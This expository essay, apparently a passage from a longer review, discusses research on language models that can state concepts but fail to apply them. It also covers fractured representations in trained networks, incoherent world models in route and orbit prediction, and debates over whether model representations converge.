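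People may show the same gap between defining and using a concept. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often pass exams by memorising definitions and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. M., the coconut seller in Recife, recited the school routine for multiplication while misapplying it. The post also fairly criticises the doubled rates as confusing, but it mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

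Mancoridis and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the post, but they anticipated two of its objections in their paper. They answer the suggestion that people would fail too with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct. Such examples are striking, but the researchers picked them by hand, and they cannot replace a measured human error rate.

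The other objection is that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required correct answers to up to four classification questions, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more correctly. The share that did so rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra questions, an improvement they call modest. If all ten answers had to be right, however, the standard is severe. A model that got each question right 91 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet it only about 40 percent of the time.

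The argument about exams does not depend on the exact failure rates. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also advises researchers not to simply give language models tests designed for people, because nobody knows whether a model's "cognition" can be meaningfully compared with a person's. But models do seem able to apply some concepts readily. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that a subtle difference between cases affected models' judgements about applying rules as it did people's. Extra reasoning did not significantly change most models' judgements, which suggests that these models could apply the concept without working it out first.

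### The same gap in models of 2026

All the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated their benchmark on 2026 models, so the failure rates they reported should not be applied to current models. However, several studies from 2026 describe models that state a rule and then do not follow it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three leading models on an invented world in which quantities in four very different domains all decayed at the same rate. The models had to work out this law and then calculate with it. None of the 15 trials passed every stage. Claude found the law in four of its five trials and failed the calculations in all of them. Models that had named the decay correctly typically went on to calculate a particular case with the familiar rules of ordinary physics.

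*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compared a Qwen3.8 model with people in games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, a key must match a goal in shape, colour and orientation. When a tile that changes the key's colour first appeared, the model mentioned it in all four recorded plays, but in three of them the model walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people in the comparison used the colour tile before the tile that turns the key.

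Aioanei and colleagues also provide good evidence that many such failures are lapses in performance. They chose eight levels on which one play had gone much worse than another. In six of them, the model had found a useful rule during the worse play, but then misread or miscalculated evidence it already had. They also restored failed plays at four earlier points and let the model continue without help, and it completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts. Mancoridis and colleagues collected only one answer per model for each concept in their generation task, so they could not see how often a second attempt would have succeeded.

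In one of the games, the model's next move matched that of a successful play in 15 of 32 replies. It matched in 15 of 16 with a note stating the fact the model had missed, but in only 3 of 16 with general advice to check. The model could use the fact when someone supplied it, but the advice did not lead it to find the fact itself.

*How Far Are We?* (2026) also finds the same gap between understanding a task and carrying it out. On problems from a mathematical modelling contest, models scored best at identifying and formulating the problem, and worst at solving it, writing the code and analysing the results. But long solutions offer many chances for error, so the lower scores do not by themselves show that the models failed to use what they had understood.

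### Writing better than people and judging worse

Before the work of Mancoridis and colleagues, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. Each task had one version that asked for a written answer and another that asked for a choice among several answers. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers and worse at choosing them, including seven sets on which both models did.

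Their hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at generating answers to a task t. If g is the score for generation and u the score for understanding, then

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a gap large enough to matter. The hypothesis does not say that models write better than they judge, only that they judge worse than people who write as well would.

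The gap grew when the wrong options were more tempting. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the others were clearly off topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own writing. When the researchers asked people to choose between answers by GPT-4 and by humans, many preferred GPT-4's because they were longer, more informative and more elegant, so fluency was part of their appeal.

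Most later research finds that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the usual result, but cites an exception in which models were better at writing checks for software than at telling which checks were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds the same pattern for factual questions and suggests that West and colleagues studied a different kind of task. In creative writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models could select a better text from their own drafts than they produced on a single attempt, which requires only that their choices be better than random.

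A gap between generating and judging, in either direction, suggests that one task uses information the other does not. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trained models to rank possible answers similarly when generating and when judging. As generators, they separated good answers from bad ones up to 7.3 percentage points better than models trained with the best earlier method, and they judged at least as well as before. This would make sense if the models had been judging with information they did not fully use when generating. But the training also rewarded correct answers directly, which may account for some of the gain.

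### Grammar that models use and grammar they can describe

A person can speak a language well without being able to describe its grammar, and the same may be true of a language model. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 192 linguistic features into multiple-choice questions about 2,660 languages. One asks how large a language's set of consonants is, and another whether it has separate words for "hand" and "arm". The models had to choose an option without explaining it:

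| | Average over all features | Questions about English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing would average 23.4 percent. Always choosing the world's most common answer to each question would average 53.9 percent, well above any model's average.

The low averages are poor evidence of a gap between using grammar and describing it, because the models probably can't do either well in most of these languages. Of the roughly 2,500 languages that Arčon and colleagues graded by their presence online, 2,191 were in the lowest class and only 25 were in the top two classes, which include Spanish and Hungarian. In an earlier test of 101 languages, which they cite, models were good at preferring grammatical sentences in languages with plenty of text online and much worse in the rest.

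The results for English are more relevant. Gemma writes fluent English but answered only 39 percent of the questions about it correctly. GPT-4o scored between 65 and 70 percent on each of its ten best languages, which included English, Hebrew, Russian and Thai. Arčon and colleagues did not test people, and many people who speak perfect English could not say whether it has an average number of consonants either. The questions also require comparing English with other languages, which is not necessary for writing it correctly.

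Among 100 well-documented languages, GPT-4o was more accurate on those with a larger online presence (a correlation of 0.73). The size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of accuracy for all three models. Arčon and colleagues suggest that languages with a larger online presence also have more descriptions of their grammar online. If so, a model may learn to write a language from texts in it and to describe the language from texts about it. Similarly, Haiku's account of how it adds seems to come from people's explanations of addition.

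### What answers alone can establish

Two conflicting answers can show that a model did not use a piece of information everywhere it was needed. GPT-4o ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out", although it could tell that the two words do not rhyme. We can see from these answers alone, without looking inside the model, that the information was not fully available.

The answers cannot show why GPT-4o misapplied the concept. One record that is hard to reach would produce the same behaviour as two separate records, as with Jack, who could not name the person in 23-H. GPT-4o might also have reached the right record but given more weight to something else, such as the sound of "frost". Correct answers would be just as ambiguous, as with the five tasks about Lena Hart.

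More behavioural tests can narrow the possibilities. If GPT-4o usually completed the poem correctly on other attempts, "soft" would look like a slip. If it succeeded only when the prompt reminded it which lines had to rhyme, the problem would be in applying the rule. But researchers would have to intervene in the model's activations to find out which word it was using as its rhyme target. In an open model that makes the same mistake, they could replace the activation at "out" with one from a line that ends in "day", and then do the same at "frost". If only the change at "frost" altered the last word of the third line, the model would be writing a couplet even though it could explain ABAB.

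## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

Even a complete record of a network's behaviour would not reveal how it works inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a point (its coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour. Running the network on every point produces a picture, which is a complete record of its behaviour. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to make such a record.

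One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose favourites, and the software altered and combined the networks that drew them to produce the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection. The site had no target picture, and the pictures that led to the skull were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull.

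Kumar and colleagues made the other network by ordinary training. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes, then gave a copy random weights. They trained the copy to reproduce the skull by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. Language models learn by the same method. After 100,000 steps the two pictures looked identical, and the networks differed only in their weights.

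Every neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides seem to match only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

### Changing one weight at a time

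The researchers then varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. Varying one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and varying another makes it wink. Most changes to this network leave a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing almost any weight smears the picture and breaks its symmetry.

A little algebra explains how a network can keep its symmetry when its weights change. Some Picbreeder neurons compute a bell-shaped curve,

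g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1.

Squaring removes the sign, so g(−x) = g(x). If later neurons receive the horizontal position only through g, the colour is some function F(g(x), y), which is the same at x and −x. Changing the later weights can therefore alter the face but cannot make it lopsided. (The actual skull is slightly lopsided, so its network must also use x in some other way.) In the trained network, by contrast, many separate contributions happen to add up to matching colours on the two sides, and changing one of them breaks the match.

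Kumar and colleagues call a representation *fractured* if it holds one regularity in several unconnected pieces, as the trained network does with the two sides of the face. A representation is *entangled* if things that should be independent change together. In the trained network that draws an apple, for example, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem, while the evolved network has a weight that swings only the stem. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which holds each regularity once and represents independent things separately.

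Fracture can keep a model from using what it learns in one subject in another. If a model had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, learning a better method in calculus would not improve its arithmetic in physics.

The researchers checked whether the trained network looked disorderly only because they had examined its neurons one by one, while the meaningful directions ran across many neurons. They redrew the activations along the directions of greatest variation, but this made the layers of the trained skull network only slightly tidier. They also varied the weights along random directions and found the same contrast between the networks as before. Training networks with a more standard kind of neuron did not remove the disorder either.

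The experiment proves that networks with identical output can have different internal structures. Block made a similar point with a thought experiment about a lookup table, but this experiment used two real networks with the same layers. It does not show how common either structure is. The detailed comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), each the result of people's selections over many generations. Training a network on a single picture also does little to favor a symmetry rule, because learning each half separately reduces the error just as well.

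The difference between the two networks may come from aiming at a fixed target rather than from gradient descent. In an earlier study, which Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with its pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

The weight changes are also only indirect evidence about what each network could learn next, because training moves all the weights together in a useful direction. A more direct test would be to train both networks to draw the skull with its mouth open and compare how quickly they learned.

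### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large language models are fractured and entangled too. They offer three pairs of requests as evidence, each of which they tried about three times:

| Model | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers | Adding 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese |
| GPT-4o | Replacing every other number in a list of seven | Replacing every other word in a sentence of seven |
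| GPT-4o, making images | A man with an extra thumb on one hand | An ape with an extra thumb on one hand |

They consider the GPT-3 example clear evidence that the model added in different ways in different contexts. But the example compares only two questions, and nobody looked inside the model. GPT-3 could have had one addition mechanism that received a wrong number when the question was about birds. Naganna and colleagues found something like this in Llama models, which used many of the same neurons in their late layers for symbols, code and word problems but were much more accurate in some notations than in others.

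The replies about words are weak evidence of fracture for another reason. In two of GPT-4o's three wrong replies, the model replaced all the right words, and its only mistake was also changing "am" to "are" to agree with the new subject, "You" or "We". This fits entanglement, which Kumar and colleagues also suggest, better than it fits a missing procedure.

GPT-4 added the birds correctly, but its answers don't show whether it has unified its methods of addition or has learned enough separate cases to hide that the methods are still separate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

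They also cite Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total. But a patchwork of partial rules can still serve many tasks. Haiku uses some of the same addition features in a sum, a table and a bibliography. Gaber and colleagues' models are a better example of fracture, because they learned English and a renumbered copy of it as two languages, and facts did not transfer between them. Fine-tuning on insecure code may be an example of entanglement, because it changed models' answers on other subjects.

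### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without having the structure people expect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

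The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same final destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same onward routes after either one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions had streets with impossible orientations and streets that ran over one another.

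An incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent when random legal detours replaced 1 percent of its turns. But the random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when detours replaced half of its turns.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

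Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had been predicting orbits by computing this force, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to report it. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

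They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), did not contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression on its predictions produced Newton's law every time.

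The five formulas are weaker evidence against the model than they appear. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so five bad fits do not show that the model had learned five laws. A planet's mass also has no effect on its own orbit in these simulations, so the model could not infer the mass from the positions. Its fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system, but it had to retain and use them, while the comparison method was given the masses. The model also failed a fairer test on our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled each planet's forces to make its mass irrelevant.

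The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked for the missing values. Most predictions were poor, but the researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces, so the models may have known Newton's law without recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

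The results for the board game Othello are more mixed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report the board, it often reported a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves. The model had evidently learned enough about the board to choose moves but not enough to describe it. Yet training on games also helped with a new task. A transformer trained on games correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one without that training.

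*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure with orbits. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated representation for each, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so only roughly. It also received a long history of positions, which let it continue the curve without computing any force, much as Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

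Newton's law needs only the last two positions. For a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³ · (Δt)²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits without dividing the coordinates into bins. In a model that saw only two positions at a time, a probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. In a model that saw 100 positions, the figure was about 0.9 for the force but 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse, and this model predicted the orbits more accurately.

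A model can therefore have an orderly structure that differs from the one researchers look for. For example, an ellipse predicts an orbit well but does not directly give the force. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which show what information a model contains but not whether the model uses it.

### Do large models converge on one picture of the world?

Kumar and colleagues argued against what they call representational optimism, the expectation that good representations develop by themselves as models grow. Its best-known version is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks represent things more and more alike as they get larger, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they all model the same reality. An optimist could add that haphazard representations would be unlikely to turn out alike in different networks.

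Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For CKA, the score that two unrelated sets of activations get by chance grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of values in an activation and n is the number of inputs, so wider models get higher scores. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which raises the best score expected by chance.

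To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, repeated the whole comparison, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Most of the convergence in overall similarity disappeared. An input's closest neighbours in one model still tended to be its closest neighbours in another, but the distances between inputs did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

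Two other 2026 works also find that the evidence falls short of the original claim. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible standards of agreement from weak to strong, with the claimed convergence at the top and overlap between neighbours near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake chance correlations for representation, and suggests that a stronger version would have to examine how systems use their representations in tasks.

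### Similar activations and different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared similarity with performance. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. The average CKA scores, for pairs among 14 of the models, were:

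| What they compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Layers before the split | 0.875 |
| Layers after the split | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Models with random weights | 0.864 |
| The same models after training | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, so high similarity is not a sign of success. Mathematics was an exception, with similarity scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Untrained models were also more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from the design transformers share.

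The claim about reasoning is less certain. A model's last layers prepare its next token, and these models have different vocabularies, so their late activations could differ even if they had reasoned in the same way. The raw scores may also be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe, because each activation contains more values than there were problems. Inflation could not produce the sharp drop after the split, but it could affect the smaller differences.

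Usama and Chang also looked for shared information about whether an answer was right. Probes trained on one model predicted whether another was right with 66 percent accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.9 percent. Removing the directions that the probes used changed only 5.5 percent of answers, even on problems that most models solved. Usama and Chang infer that models share this information without using it. But the probes found so little of it that removing it might have changed few answers even if the models did use it.

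Even perfect agreement between models would not show that either one shares its knowledge across tasks. If researchers trained a second network to draw the skull, starting from the same random weights and following exactly the same steps, the two networks would agree perfectly at every layer, but both would still represent the left and right sides of the face separately.

### Evidence of order inside language models

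Better evidence against Kumar and colleagues' conjecture comes from inside single models. Besides the small subspace that seems common to prose, mathematics and code, there is evidence that models combine the parts of a sentence in an orderly way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested an old proposal that a network represents a sentence as a sum of words, each tied to its grammatical role. For "the actor will see the chef", the activation would be

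h ≈ W( f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object ) + b.

Each f is a list of numbers for a word, and each r is a list of numbers for a role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. The table W and the list b convert the result into the model's activations. With f, r, W and b fitted to each model, the formula had an R² above 0.60 for three language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, and above 0.90 for models designed to represent whole sentences.

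To the extent that the formula fits, the subject, verb and object make separate contributions, and changing one doesn't affect what the others contribute. That is evidence against entanglement, though only from sentences that followed the same template. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because if the lists for words are long enough, the formula can fit just as well when "chef" as a subject and "chef" as an object contribute patterns with nothing in common.

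*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models can also bring separate representations together while they work. It tested several reasoning models on Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle whose actions have misleading names. As the models reasoned, their representation of each action moved towards the average of that action's representations across different sets of names, and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Representations of different actions moved apart. A model's weights do not change while it reasons, so the model may have to build this common representation again for the next puzzle.
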